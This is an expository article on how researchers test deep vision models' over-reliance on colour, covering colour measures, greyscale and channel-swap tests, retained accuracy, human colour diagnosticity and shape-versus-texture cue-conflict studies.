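# Over-reliance on colour in deep vision models: how it is tested and what the tests show

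## How colour enters an image and what counts as relying on it too much

A deep vision model is a neural network, a program that uses millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an image into an answer about it, such as the name of the object in the picture. The model learns to distinguish a bus from a lorry by training on a large collection of labelled pictures, rather than by following hand-written rules. Training adjusts the weights until the model's answers match the labels, and any regularity that helps with the match, including colour, can end up in the weights. American school buses are nearly all yellow, so yellow predicts the label "school bus", and a model that has learned little else about school buses will do well until it is shown one in another colour.

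Researchers call a cue a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data but not in general. They test for colour shortcuts by changing the colours in an image and counting the model's mistakes. These counts are easy to misread, partly because most ways of changing colour also change something else, and partly because some mistakes on recoloured images are reasonable.

### Light, surfaces and three numbers

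A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels. Each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, which usually run from 0 to 255; three equal numbers make a grey. Each number depends on the light falling on the scene, the illuminant, and on the surface's reflectance, the share of that light it sends back. For a matt surface, and for each of the three channels separately:

pixel value ≈ shading × illuminant × reflectance

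Shading depends on the surface's angle to the light and is the same for all three colour channels. *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* (2025) uses a fuller equation, which multiplies illuminant, reflectance and sensor sensitivity at each visible wavelength and sums the products. It has a separate term for glossy highlights, which have the colour of the light rather than the surface. The simpler equation is only approximate for the values in an ordinary image file, because cameras apply a curve (gamma correction) to the measured light before storing it.

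Because the light's colour is multiplied by the surface's reflectance, different surfaces under different lights can produce the same pixel. White paper that reflects 0.9 of the light in every channel, under a lamp with red, green and blue strengths of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, gives 0.90, 0.72 and 0.45. Yellowish paper with those reflectances gives the same three numbers under a white lamp, so the two cases can't be told apart from the pixel alone. People mostly see surface colours as stable when the light changes, an ability psychologists call colour constancy. *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner, 2026) points out that they do this despite being rather poor at judging the light itself. A model without a similar ability can fail when the light changes colour.

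Changes in the amount of light do less harm, since they scale all three channels together. In an example photograph from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the red and green values have a correlation of 0.954.

### Hue, saturation, chroma and luminance

The three channels rise and fall together, so people who work with colour usually convert them into other quantities. A school-bus yellow of (240, 190, 30) illustrates the conversion.

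The simplest measure of chroma, the distance from grey, is the largest of the three numbers minus the smallest, which for the bus is 240 − 30 = 210. Saturation is chroma divided by the largest number, here 0.875. The largest number, 240, is called "value", and hue, saturation and value make up the HSV system. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, with red at 0°, yellow at 60°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. When red is the largest number and blue the smallest, the hue is 60° × (green − blue) / chroma. For the bus this is about 46°, an orange-leaning yellow.

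If shade halves the bus's red, green and blue to (120, 95, 15), value and chroma also halve, but hue and saturation don't change. *Introduction to Computer Vision* shows the benefit on an artificial orange disk, brightly lit on one side and dim on the other. Selecting pixels by hue recovered the disk perfectly, while selecting them by a fixed range of red, green and blue values missed the dark side and scored 0.710 out of 1 for overlap. This advantage applies only to dimmer light. A bluish light might cut the bus's red to 60% and its green to 80%, which would move the hue from 46° to 64°, past yellow towards green.

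Luminance is perceived brightness, and here the three channels do not count equally, because the eye is most sensitive to green. The usual weights come from a television standard, the ITU's *Studio encoding parameters of digital television* (2011):

luminance = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

For the bus, the weighted sum is 71.8 + 111.5 + 3.4, or about 187. Strictly, a weighted sum of gamma-corrected numbers is called "luma", but vision papers generally call it luminance. Luminance and HSV value can differ greatly. Pure yellow and pure blue have the same HSV value, but under the ITU standard their luminances are 0.886 and 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

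### What the common operations do to a pixel

Greyscale conversion replaces all three numbers with the luminance, so the bus becomes (187, 187, 187). Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, copy the grey channel three times in this way so that the network still receives the three channels it expects. (CNNs, convolutional neural networks, are a long-established design of vision model.)

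*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) defines hue rotation as shifting every pixel's hue by the same angle, wrapping round after a full circle. Saturation and value do not change. Half a turn changes the bus's colour to (30, 80, 240), a strong blue.

A channel swap reorders the three numbers. Singh and colleagues put green in the red position, blue in the green and red in the blue, which turns the bus into (190, 30, 240), a purple. This reordering rotates the hue by 240°. Exchanging only two channels mirrors the colour wheel instead.

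| Operation | Pixel | Hue | Luminance | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (240, 190, 30) | 46° | 187 | 153 |
| Greyscale | (187, 187, 187) | none | 187 | 187 |
| Hue rotation, 180° | (30, 80, 240) | 226° | 83 | 117 |
| Channel swap | (190, 30, 240) | 286° | 102 | 153 |

In the last row, the plain average of the three numbers stays at 153 because they are only reordered, but the luminance drops from 187 to 102. Suppose the bus stands on a grey road at (120, 120, 120). Swapping channels can't change a grey, so the road stays the same, while the bus goes from 67 steps lighter than the road to 18 steps darker. The bus's outline is in the same place, but the contrast along it is much weaker and is reversed.

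Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, describe channel shuffling as leaving intensity unaltered. Shuffling preserves the plain average of the channels but not luminance. If a model misclassifies a channel-shuffled image, the cause may therefore be the change in colour or the changed pattern of light and dark, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone. Hue rotation in HSV has the same problem.

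Greyscale conversion is cleaner, but it would still make the yellow bus vanish in front of a grey wall at 187. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how well greyscale conversion preserves edges and fine texture in photographs and got scores between 0.994 and 0.996, where 1 means no change. However, these scores can't detect the loss of edges that exist only in colour, because the measures come from Burgert and colleagues, who define them on greyscale versions of the originals.

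A region mask is a map the same size as the picture, with a 1 for each pixel inside a chosen region and a 0 for every other pixel. It lets the experimenter turn a bus purple without changing the sky or road, or hide the bus and keep the rest. Without a mask, the experimenter cannot tell from a recolouring test whether a model uses the bus's paint or the blue of the sky.

### Shape, texture and colour

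Testing reliance on colour also requires defining the cues that remain when colour is removed. Burgert and colleagues define shape as the information in contours and spatial arrangement, from the whole outline down to the parts. They define texture as repetitive pattern and fine surface detail, and colour as the chromatic information that is independent of layout and texture. On a school bus, the long box with its row of windows is shape, the ribbing along the side is texture, and the yellow is colour.

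The division between colour and texture is approximate, because texture consists largely of small differences between light and dark, which a channel swap also disturbs. Burgert and colleagues accept that no transformation completely isolates one kind of information.

### When colour is the right evidence

Colour reliance is how much a model's performance falls when images lose or change their colour but keep their other cues as far as possible. High reliance is not in itself a fault. A model that sorts tomatoes into ripe and unripe will probably do badly on grey images, but so would a human expert. If someone recolours a red tomato green, the model answers "unripe", which seems reasonable because the picture now shows an unripe tomato.

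Painting a bus purple does not change what kind of vehicle it is. If a vehicle classifier recognises the bus before it is painted but calls it a lorry afterwards, the model is relying too much on colour. Identifying this over-reliance requires knowing that the correct label stays the same when the colour changes, which accuracy figures do not show.

A large drop in accuracy on greyscale images would be a fault in a network trained on pictures of vehicles, but it can be reasonable in one trained on medical images. Burgert and colleagues trained networks on several medical collections and found that converting the images to greyscale cut accuracy substantially on most of them. They attributed this to the task, since reading a skin lesion or a stained tissue slide often means reading its colours.

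Reliance also differs from what Jiang and colleagues call cue preference, which is the cue a model follows when two cues point to different answers. A grey bus lacks the usual yellow, while a purple bus also adds a colour that may point towards another class. Singh and colleagues measure these effects separately, using the gap in performance between original and grey pictures to measure how much the correct colour helps, and the further gap between grey and wrongly coloured pictures to measure how much a false colour harms.

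### Retained accuracy

Models differ in how good they are to begin with, so researchers usually divide:

retained accuracy = accuracy on altered images / accuracy on the originals

Burgert and colleagues tested networks on sixteen everyday categories. ResNet50, a standard CNN trained here with a basic recipe, scored 95.4% on the original images. Its retained accuracy, which is greyscale accuracy divided by original accuracy, was 0.924, so it classified about 88.1% of the grey images correctly. EfficientNet, another CNN, scored 85.6% on the originals and had a retained accuracy of 0.987, which gives about 84.5% in greyscale. ResNet50 classified more grey images correctly, but by this measure it relied more on colour because it lost a larger share of its original accuracy.

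The simple ratio makes models look more robust than they are on tasks with few classes, because guessing alone gets many answers right. Suppose a model tells buses from lorries with 90% accuracy, and recolouring reduces this to 60%. Its retained accuracy is 0.67, even though guessing would be right 50% of the time. For comparisons across datasets, Burgert and colleagues therefore subtract the chance level from both accuracies first, which gives (60 − 50) / (90 − 50), or 0.25. Figures from the two formulas are not comparable.

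Even after subtracting chance, an accuracy drop reflects both how much the model relied on the cue and how much useful information the alteration destroyed, as Jiang and colleagues argue. A harsher alteration therefore produces a bigger drop in any model. The altered images may also be unlike anything in the training data, which is partly why Singh and colleagues chose their channel swap. On one dataset, they measured how far each alteration moved the images from the originals with a statistic that is zero for identical distributions. The statistic was 0.06 for greyscale, 0.1 for the channel swap and 0.3 for photographic negatives.

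Average accuracy can also stay high when a model fails completely on a few classes. Suppose a model has 80% accuracy on each of a hundred equally common classes, and in greyscale it drops to zero on five of them but is unchanged on the rest. Its retained accuracy is 0.95. Someone who saw only that figure would call the model robust, even though it could no longer recognise, for example, a lemon.

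### What colour does for people

Research on human vision suggests that the five classes are likely to be ones with a characteristic colour. Tanaka and Presnell (1999), in *Color diagnosticity in object recognition*, proposed that the more strongly an object is associated with a particular colour, the more colour helps people recognise it. Colour should therefore help more with a tomato than with a book, which has no characteristic colour (the book example is from *Is “sky” bluer than “grass” is green?*).

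To find such objects they gave thirty students 48 names and ten seconds per name to list three perceptual features. Afterwards the students wrote down each object's typical colour. The twelve objects whose colour came first most often, and on whose colour at least 80% agreed, counted as highly colour-diagnostic: taxi, fire engine, lemon, carrot and so on. The twelve at the other end included hammer, lamp and dog. Having a typical colour was not enough. Nine in ten students called a chair brown, but none of them thought brown worth listing. (Everyone called a school bus yellow and 70% listed that first, which left it a little short of the top twelve.)

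In a naming test, 36 new students named colour-diagnostic objects faster and more accurately in colour than in grey. Colour made no difference for low-diagnostic objects. Because the two sets of objects might have differed in how recognisable their shapes were, Tanaka and Presnell chose new low-diagnostic objects that people recognised about as fast in grey as the colour-diagnostic ones. They also added pictures in wrong colours. Thirty students saw a name, then a picture, and pressed a key to say whether they matched. For colour-diagnostic objects, they took an average of 612 milliseconds with the natural colour, 667 in grey and 718 with a wrong colour. For low-diagnostic objects, the averages were 630, 635 and 662, and these differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

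The effect is less consistent for individual objects, as people responded faster to the colour version across all the tasks only for carrot, corn and lemon. Eight of the twelve colour-diagnostic objects were fruit or vegetables, while none of the low-diagnostic ones were, so the kind of object may explain some of the difference. Wurm, Legge and colleagues (1993), in *Color improves object recognition in normal and low vision*, had earlier found that people named foods faster in colour but that the gain was unrelated to colour diagnosticity. Tanaka and Presnell replied that most foods are colour-diagnostic, which leaves little variation in which a relationship could show.

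Colour helps people recognise objects, especially colour-diagnostic ones, which are objects strongly associated with a particular colour. *The role of color in object recognition*, a meta-analysis of 35 experiments with 1,535 participants, put the benefit at 0.43 standard deviations for colour-diagnostic objects and a smaller 0.18 for other objects.

Wrong colours mainly slow people down. Across all the objects in the matching test, errors rose only from 2% with natural colours to 5% with wrong ones. A neural network takes the same time on every image, so when Singh and colleagues applied the comparison of natural, grey and wrongly coloured images to networks, they had to measure errors instead.

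## Recolouring the whole picture: greyscale, hue rotation and channel swaps

The simplest test of colour reliance is to take a network trained on ordinary colour photographs, recolour a set of test photographs by applying one rule to every pixel, and compare the network's accuracy on the original and recoloured versions. This requires no region masks or retraining, so researchers can test any network whose weights they can get. Most of the networks below date from 2012 to 2021, so their scores describe an earlier generation of models.

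### School buses and minivans

In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) report a case of colour reliance that they found while developing a tool to show which parts of a picture a network needs. They applied the tool to VGG16, a 2014 CNN trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have long used to train and compare image classifiers.

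The tool lays a mask over the photograph with three settings for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. A setting of 1 keeps that channel as it is. A setting of 0 replaces it with the average of the training data, so a pixel with three zeros turns grey. Starting with every setting at 1, the program adjusts the mask to make this sum as small as possible:

mismatch with the network's original answer + λ × total of the settings

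The mismatch term grows as the network's confidence in its original class falls. The other term penalises everything the mask keeps, with weight λ. After 500 rounds of adjustment, the mask keeps roughly the least the network needs to give the same answer. Each colour channel has its own setting, so the program can discard an object's colour and keep its edges.

An unrestricted program that explains a network's decision by masking the picture can create patterns that happen to trigger the network. In a trial on 1,000 images, it produced an explanation every time for a class that wasn't in the picture. Wagner and colleagues cut this rate to 0.2% for VGG16 by letting a neuron respond to the masked picture only where it had responded to the original.

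Yellow dominated what the program kept for school buses, while for minivans it kept mainly edges, and the paint colour only in some pictures. Wagner and colleagues treated this as a first indication and checked it with channel swaps. They used the two reorderings that move all three channels, which turn a yellow bus purple or turquoise (30, 240, 190). Of the 42 school buses that VGG16 had classified correctly in their natural colours, four kept their label after one swap and three after the other, an average of 8.3%. Of the 21 correctly classified minivans, 15 and 20 kept theirs, an average of 83.3%.

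Some classes were affected more than school buses. In 80 of the 1,000 classes, at least 75% of the correctly classified images lost their label. The 19 most affected classes were ten dog breeds, seven foods, rapeseed and the goldfinch. In four of these, no image kept its label: the redbone (a red hound), the Rhodesian ridgeback, potpie and French loaf. All the correctly classified zebra and electric fan images kept theirs.

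The zebra result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a channel swap can't alter black, white or grey, so only the zebra's surroundings change. The same applies to the only two dog breeds among the 19 least affected classes, the silver-grey Weimaraner and the white Sealyham terrier. Tractors and African chameleons are more informative because they usually have strong colours, yet about 96% of them kept their labels.

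A score of zero isn't always clear evidence of over-reliance on colour. A red coat is part of what makes a dog a redbone, so "redbone" may no longer be the right answer for a purple hound. A purple school bus is still clearly a school bus, so it is better evidence, even though its score is slightly higher.

### Missing colour and wrong colour

A channel swap on its own can't show whether VGG16 failed because it missed the yellow or because purple suggested something else. The three-way comparison by Singh and colleagues, with natural, greyscale and swapped copies of the same pictures, can separate the two. They ran it on three general collections (CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet) and three specialised ones, of birds, flowers and pet breeds. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, in four ways:

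- from scratch, with only random rotation, cropping and flipping of the training images;
- by fine-tuning, which means starting with weights learned on ImageNet and continuing on the new collection;
- by fine-tuning with colour jitter, which randomly changes hue, saturation, brightness and contrast;
- by "channel switch pre-training", which adds random channel reordering to the jitter and then finishes with a round of training on natural colours only.

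The table gives accuracy in per cent for the first and last of these.

| Collection (classes) | Scratch: natural | Scratch: grey | Scratch: swapped | Channel switch: natural | Channel switch: grey | Channel switch: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 59.1 | 29.9 | 22.9 | 60.2 | 37.8 | 45.8 |
| STL-10 (10) | 70.3 | 64.1 | 52.5 | 87.2 | 84.0 | 85.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200) | 40.9 | 19.4 | 15.5 | 44.2 | 25.8 | 32.1 |
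| Birds (200) | 61.4 | 12.4 | 6.0 | 71.5 | 45.4 | 69.9 |
| Flowers (102) | 92.0 | 16.9 | 9.7 | 97.2 | 85.4 | 96.2 |
| Pets (37) | 68.6 | 47.8 | 31.8 | 87.2 | 77.7 | 85.8 |

When the network was trained from scratch, its accuracy on all six collections was highest with natural colours, lower in greyscale and lowest with swapped channels. On the pets, accuracy was 21 percentage points lower in greyscale than in natural colours, and another 16 points lower with swapped channels. On the flowers, it fell by 75 points in greyscale and only 7 more with swapped channels, but greyscale accuracy was already down to 17%, which left little room for a further drop.

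Retained accuracy in greyscale ranged from 0.91 on STL-10 to 0.18 on the flowers dataset. Singh and colleagues noted that datasets with few classes retained more accuracy. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, since CIFAR-100 has about as many classes as the flowers dataset and retained 0.51. Three other CNNs, including one that uses only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, showed much the same pattern across datasets. Singh and colleagues concluded that colour reliance depends more on the task than on the network's design.

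Fine-tuning kept the order but shrank many of the gaps. On the flowers, accuracy rose from 16.9% to 64.8% on greyscale images and from 9.7% to 56.3% on channel-swapped images. Colour jitter raised these further, to 78.8% and 76.4%, while accuracy on natural colours stayed at about 97%.

With channel switch pre-training, the order reversed, and accuracy was higher on swapped pictures than on grey ones in all six collections. On the birds, swapping the channels lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 69.9%, while greyscale lowered it by 26 points. One test is therefore not enough, since the channel swap alone would suggest that the network hardly used colour. The network may have learned to use differences in colour between parts of a bird, which survive any reordering of the channels.

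The network in the last scheme reached 85.4% on grey flowers, so shape, texture and shading must be enough to identify most of them. The network that learned from scratch scored 16.9% on the same pictures because it had not learned to use those features well.

### Setting hue or saturation to zero

De and Pedersen (2021), in *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, tested a broader set of alterations on 49,101 ImageNet photographs. For hue, they set every pixel to 0° rather than rotating it. This leaves saturation and value unchanged and turns everything that had a colour into some shade of red. In other tests, they set saturation to zero, which makes the picture grey, or kept only the blue channel. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the networks they tested.

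| Network | Original | Hue 0° | Saturation 0 | Blue only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7 | 35.6 | 32.6 | 0.9 |
| VGG19 | 72.4 | 59.7 | 57.3 | 9.6 |
| ResNet | 78.3 | 67.6 | 67.4 | 18.6 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.8 | 79.9 | 79.7 | 61.6 |
| EfficientNet-B7, noisy student | 86.8 | 82.3 | 80.9 | 63.2 |

On the reddened pictures, retained accuracy rose from 0.63 for AlexNet (2012) to 0.95 for the last network in the table. "Noisy student" is a training method in which one network labels extra pictures and another learns from them with noise added. Newer networks were clearly more robust, but they also differed from the old ones in size, image resolution and training recipe, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these helped.

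The networks' mistakes tended to match the new colour. De and Pedersen report that on reddened pictures the networks favoured classes such as meat market, pomegranate and red wine, while on blue pictures they favoured jellyfish and other underwater classes, or night scenes. This suggests that the false colour was acting as evidence for the wrong class, since there would be no particular reason for the mistakes to match the colour if the pictures were merely unfamiliar to the networks.

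Two of these tests change much more than colour. Setting saturation to zero in HSV gives each pixel a grey equal to its largest channel, so the yellow bus becomes 240 instead of its luminance of 187. A strong blue of (30, 80, 240) also becomes 240, so a yellow bus would disappear against a wall of that blue. Keeping only the blue channel turns the bus into (0, 0, 30), which is nearly black, so AlexNet's 0.9% is at least partly a result of darkness.

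The same study avoids this problem with a gentler alteration in CIELAB, a colour system that stores lightness separately from a green-to-red scale and a blue-to-yellow scale. Removing the green-to-red information cut ResNet from 78.3% to 72.0%, and removing the blue-to-yellow information cut it to 69.8%. Lightness stayed the same, so these smaller drops are better evidence about colour itself, although each test removes only one of the two colour scales.

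### A random hue and the worst of a thousand

Hue rotation preserves the differences between hues, whereas setting every hue to zero removes them. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, used it to attack a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. For each picture, their program tried a random rotation. If the network still gave the right answer, the program tried another, adding random changes in saturation that could grow as the search went on. It stopped when the network made a mistake or after 1,000 attempts.

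Accuracy fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. The lower figure is a worst case, since a picture counts as a failure if the network misclassifies any one of up to a thousand recoloured versions. A single random rotation caused an error on just over 14% of pictures. The worst-case figure is useful for judging the risk from deliberate attacks, and the single-rotation figure for judging how well the network handles a typical odd colour. Neither can be compared directly with the results of Singh or Wagner and their colleagues, who applied fixed swaps without searching for one that caused errors.

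Part of the 5.7% may also have little to do with colour. Saturation can't go below 0 or above 1, so a large shift pushes many pixels to the limit and wipes out the differences between them. Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, pointed out that this distorts the structure of the picture, making some details stand out and others disappear. They kept the saturation changes small enough to avoid the problem and applied random shifts rather than searching for the most damaging ones. The accuracy of their VGG-style network on CIFAR-10 then dropped from 82.8% to 61.4%.

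The attack relies on people still being able to recognise the recoloured object. Hosseini and Poovendran illustrated this with sample pictures. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation of such images, repeats the attack on ResNet-50 and tests the images on participants screened for colour blindness.

### Changes in light and dark

A network can fail badly on photographic negatives for reasons other than colour. A negative subtracts each channel value from the maximum, so the bus's yellow (240, 190, 30) becomes blue (15, 65, 225). Everything light also turns dark.

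Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, trained one network on colour pictures of German traffic signs and another on greyscale copies. The networks scored 98.5% and 98.1% on ordinary test pictures, but 12.7% and 12.3% on negatives, compared with about 4% for guessing. The greyscale network had never seen colour, so reversing light and dark was enough to cause its drop in accuracy. A network trained on greyscale handwritten digits fell from 99.2% to 34.7% on negatives.

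Ten people sorted the same kinds of sign, using pictures of each class for reference. They scored 97.3% on colour negatives and 96.4% on grey ones, so the signs were still easy to identify. The networks failed at a task that people could do, but this failure is not evidence that they rely on colour.

Le and Kayal tried to reduce the drop in accuracy on negatives by replacing a network's first layer with units that detect edges regardless of their colour or which side is lighter. On CIFAR-10 negatives, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 82.8% to 32.7%, while the modified network's fell only from 77.5% to 76.3%. Le and Kayal attribute the ordinary network's loss partly to its reliance on colour. But their units ignore both absolute colour and the direction of contrast, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

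Channel swaps also alter light and dark, though less drastically, as with the bus that became darker than the grey road when it turned purple. A simple control is to test the network on a greyscale copy of the swapped picture as well. The bus is lighter than the road in the grey copy of the original, but slightly darker than the road in the grey copy of the swap. If the network recognises the first and misses the second, the altered contrast must be at least partly the cause.

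Neither Wagner and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues ran this control, but Wagner's two swaps partly substitute for it. Turquoise has a luminance of about 172, close to the original yellow's 187 and far from the purple's 102. If the darker paint had caused most of the failures, the network should have recognised many more turquoise buses than purple ones. It recognised three buses under one swap and four under the other. Real buses vary in their yellow, and the swaps also alter the background, but the similar counts make the change of colour the likelier cause.

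### Unfamiliar pictures

A network may also fail on a purple bus because it has never seen a picture with such colours. Singh and colleagues measured how far altered pictures were from the originals using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the distribution of pixel values before and after an alteration. They averaged it over every colour channel of every picture. On all six collections, it was smallest for greyscale, larger for the swap and largest for negatives.

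This ranking weakens the case that networks trained from scratch did worse on swapped pictures than on grey ones because the colours were wrong. Singh and colleagues suggest that the swapped pictures may have done worse because they were further from the training data. The results of channel switch pre-training also support this explanation. Networks pre-trained on reordered colours handled them almost as well as natural ones on four of the six collections, although the colours were just as wrong as before. But that training could also have taught the networks to rely less on hue, so the results don't show how much of the original drop in performance came from unfamiliarity.

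Distance doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy, though. Tiny ImageNet has the same distances as STL-10 for greyscale and for the swap, but retained accuracy in greyscale was 0.47 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.91 on STL-10. The statistic is also crude because it counts how many pixels have each value but ignores where they are, so scrambling a photograph's pixels would give a divergence of zero.

Comparing classes is often a better control. Wagner's school buses and minivans went through the same network and the same swaps. A general difficulty with oddly coloured photographs should have hurt both classes, but the minivans mostly kept their labels. However, many cars are white, silver or black, and a swap barely changes those colours. A fairer comparison would match the two classes by how much the swap changed their pixels. The tractors and chameleons suggest that the difference would remain,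 because they kept their labels even though they aren't grey.

In *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu and Shi (2022) laid 27 uniform tints over 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The transparency was always the same, so every tint weakened the contrast by the same factor and only the added colour differed. DenseNet, a CNN, scored 82.1% on the originals, 80.8% with a black or mid-grey overlay and 79.5% with a white one, but 62.7% with green and 62.9% with magenta. Weaker contrast and a shift in overall brightness lowered the score by at most about three points, while the green and magenta tints lowered it by nearly twenty. The paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for ResNet50, so DenseNet is the safer example. The experiment can't separate the effect of the wrong colour from the effect of seeing a picture as unusual as one that is green all over.

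People cope with such tints much better than networks do. In *Seeing eye-to-eye?* (2020), an overlay in a primary colour lowered median accuracy from 85.7% to 81.0% for 63 people and from 76.2% to 38.1% for three networks. The networks' drop was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few, but the human scores confirm that most of the pictures were still recognisable.

### Why some studies find almost no effect

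In other experiments, losing colour barely affected networks. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, showed people photographs for a fifth of a second and gave the same photographs to three ImageNet networks. The networks performed about as well as people on greyscale pictures and on pictures with each colour replaced by its opponent, but noise and blur hurt the networks much more than the people. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), an earlier version of this work, greyscale reduced performance by an average of 4.81% for the networks and 1.88% for people.

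VGG-19, one of the three networks, is closely related to the one that stopped recognising nearly all the school buses, so the choice of network is unlikely to explain the difference. The labels probably explain more of it. Geirhos and colleagues grouped ImageNet's classes into 16 broad categories such as dog, bird, car and chair, few of which have a typical colour. If a network mistakes a recoloured redbone for another breed of hound, Wagner and colleagues count an error, while Geirhos and colleagues would count a correct "dog". Ten of the 19 classes most affected in Wagner and colleagues' tests were dog breeds.

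The small drops are reassuring if the task is only to detect whether there is a dog in the picture, but not if it is to tell breeds of dog or species of bird apart.

### Swapping channels in training as well

Software testers use channel swaps for a different purpose, to find implementation bugs. Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, reordered the channels in both the training and test pictures, trained a new network for each of the six possible orders, and checked whether the results matched. If the program is correct, the results should be nearly the same.

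The reason lies in the network's first layer, which multiplies each channel by a weight and adds up the products:

red × weight 1 + green × weight 2 + blue × weight 3

Reordering the colour channels and their weights together leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so any network that works on normal pictures has an equally good counterpart for reordered ones. Training might not find the counterpart's exact weights, but in trials with four datasets and four network designs, test results varied little between channel orders. Large differences therefore suggest a programming mistake. Dwarakanath and colleagues planted 16 bugs in a ResNet program. This check caught four of them, and together with three other checks it caught eight.

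Passing the check is no evidence that a network ignores colour. A network that recognised school buses by their yellow alone would pass easily, because after retraining on colour-swapped pictures it would recognise them by purple instead. To measure reliance on colour, the experimenter has to swap the colours in the test pictures and leave the training pictures unchanged.

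## Removing colour, texture and shape in turn

Recolouring tests measure how much accuracy a network loses without its usual colours, but not how that loss compares with the loss from removing shape or texture. Researchers have compared the cues either by putting two of them in conflict and recording which one the network follows, or by removing them one at a time and comparing the drops in accuracy. These methods have led to opposite conclusions about whether networks depend more on shape or on texture. Neither was designed mainly to study colour, but both provide some evidence about it.

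### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, put shape and texture in conflict. They collected 160 colour photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and clock, and 48 colour photographs of textures, three per category. For animals, the texture was a close-up of skin or fur. For bottles, it was a picture crowded with bottles. They kept only photographs that all four of their test networks classified correctly.

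They then used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the style of another. It adjusts the pixels until the layout of features matches the object photograph while the overall statistics of those features match the texture photograph. This produced 1,280 pictures, including a cat covered in elephant skin. Ten people and the four networks sorted them into the 16 categories, and the score counted only answers that matched one of the two cues:

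shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. ResNet-50's top answer for the cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant".

This test can't isolate colour. The textures came from colour photographs, and style transfer copies their colours along with their patterns, so the cat with elephant skin is grey as well as wrinkled. A network that answers "elephant" may be responding to either, but its answer counts as a texture choice. Geirhos and colleagues found that people and networks recognised grey copies of the 160 object photographs as accurately as the colour originals. They therefore didn't need colour when shape and texture agreed, but it may still have influenced their answers when the two conflicted.

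A better control is to repeat the conflict with grey textures, as *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) does with its own four-class pictures. When the texture always matched the class in training, classifiers named the object's true class in only 2.6% of conflicting test pictures with grey textures and 4.6% of those with randomly coloured ones. When the texture matched no more often than chance, the figures were 81.4% and 82.6%. Texture can therefore mislead a classifier without colour, although this doesn't show how much colour contributed to the elephant answers.

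Burgert and colleagues, who dispute the earlier paper's claim, raised other objections to the test. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so a CNN has more evidence of texture than of shape to add up across the image. The human participants answered by clicking icons that showed each category's outline, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Many of the pictures are also hard to read. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 22 people asked to name both cues in such pictures got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. Shape bias doesn't measure how often a network recognises the cues, so a network that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that names 80% and 20%.

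### Six ways to damage a picture

Burgert and colleagues preferred to damage one cue at a time and measure the loss in accuracy. They used two operations for each cue.

| Cue | Operation | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Patch shuffle | Cuts it into a grid of squares and puts them in random order |
| Shape | Patch rotation | Turns the squares but leaves each in its place |
| Texture | Bilateral filter | Smooths surfaces while largely sparing strong edges |
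| Texture | Gaussian blur | Smooths everything, including edges |
| Colour | Greyscale | Keeps only luminance |
| Colour | Channel shuffle | Reorders red, green and blue at random |

To check that the operations affected the intended features, they altered 800 ImageNet photographs and took four measurements. Two measure texture, by how much brightness varies within small windows and how much of the picture consists of rapid changes between light and dark. The other two measure shape, by comparing the edges and the brightness gradients with those of the original. A score of 1 means no measured loss.

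The bilateral filter lowered the average texture score to 0.52 and left shape at 0.80. Gaussian blur lowered texture further, to 0.35, but also lowered shape to 0.66. Shuffling the squares of a 6 × 6 grid cut the shape score to 0.18, and rotating them cut it to 0.29, while texture stayed at 1.00 in both cases.

Those perfect texture scores are weak evidence that cutting up a picture leaves its texture unchanged. The cuts create sharp new borders between the squares, which add fine detail, but the formulas cap the texture scores at 1, so they cannot show an increase.

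The checks covered only the shape and texture operations. Jiang and colleagues' measurements cover greyscale, but channel shuffle is a more doubtful test of colour alone because it also changes luminance.

### What people and networks kept

The main experiment used 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories. Twenty people each saw every photograph once, in one of five versions: original, shuffled on a 3 × 3 grid, shuffled on a 6 × 6 grid, smoothed with the bilateral filter, or greyscale. The 3 × 3 shuffle disrupts the object's overall outline, which Burgert and colleagues call global shape. The 6 × 6 shuffle also breaks up the object's parts, which they call local shape.

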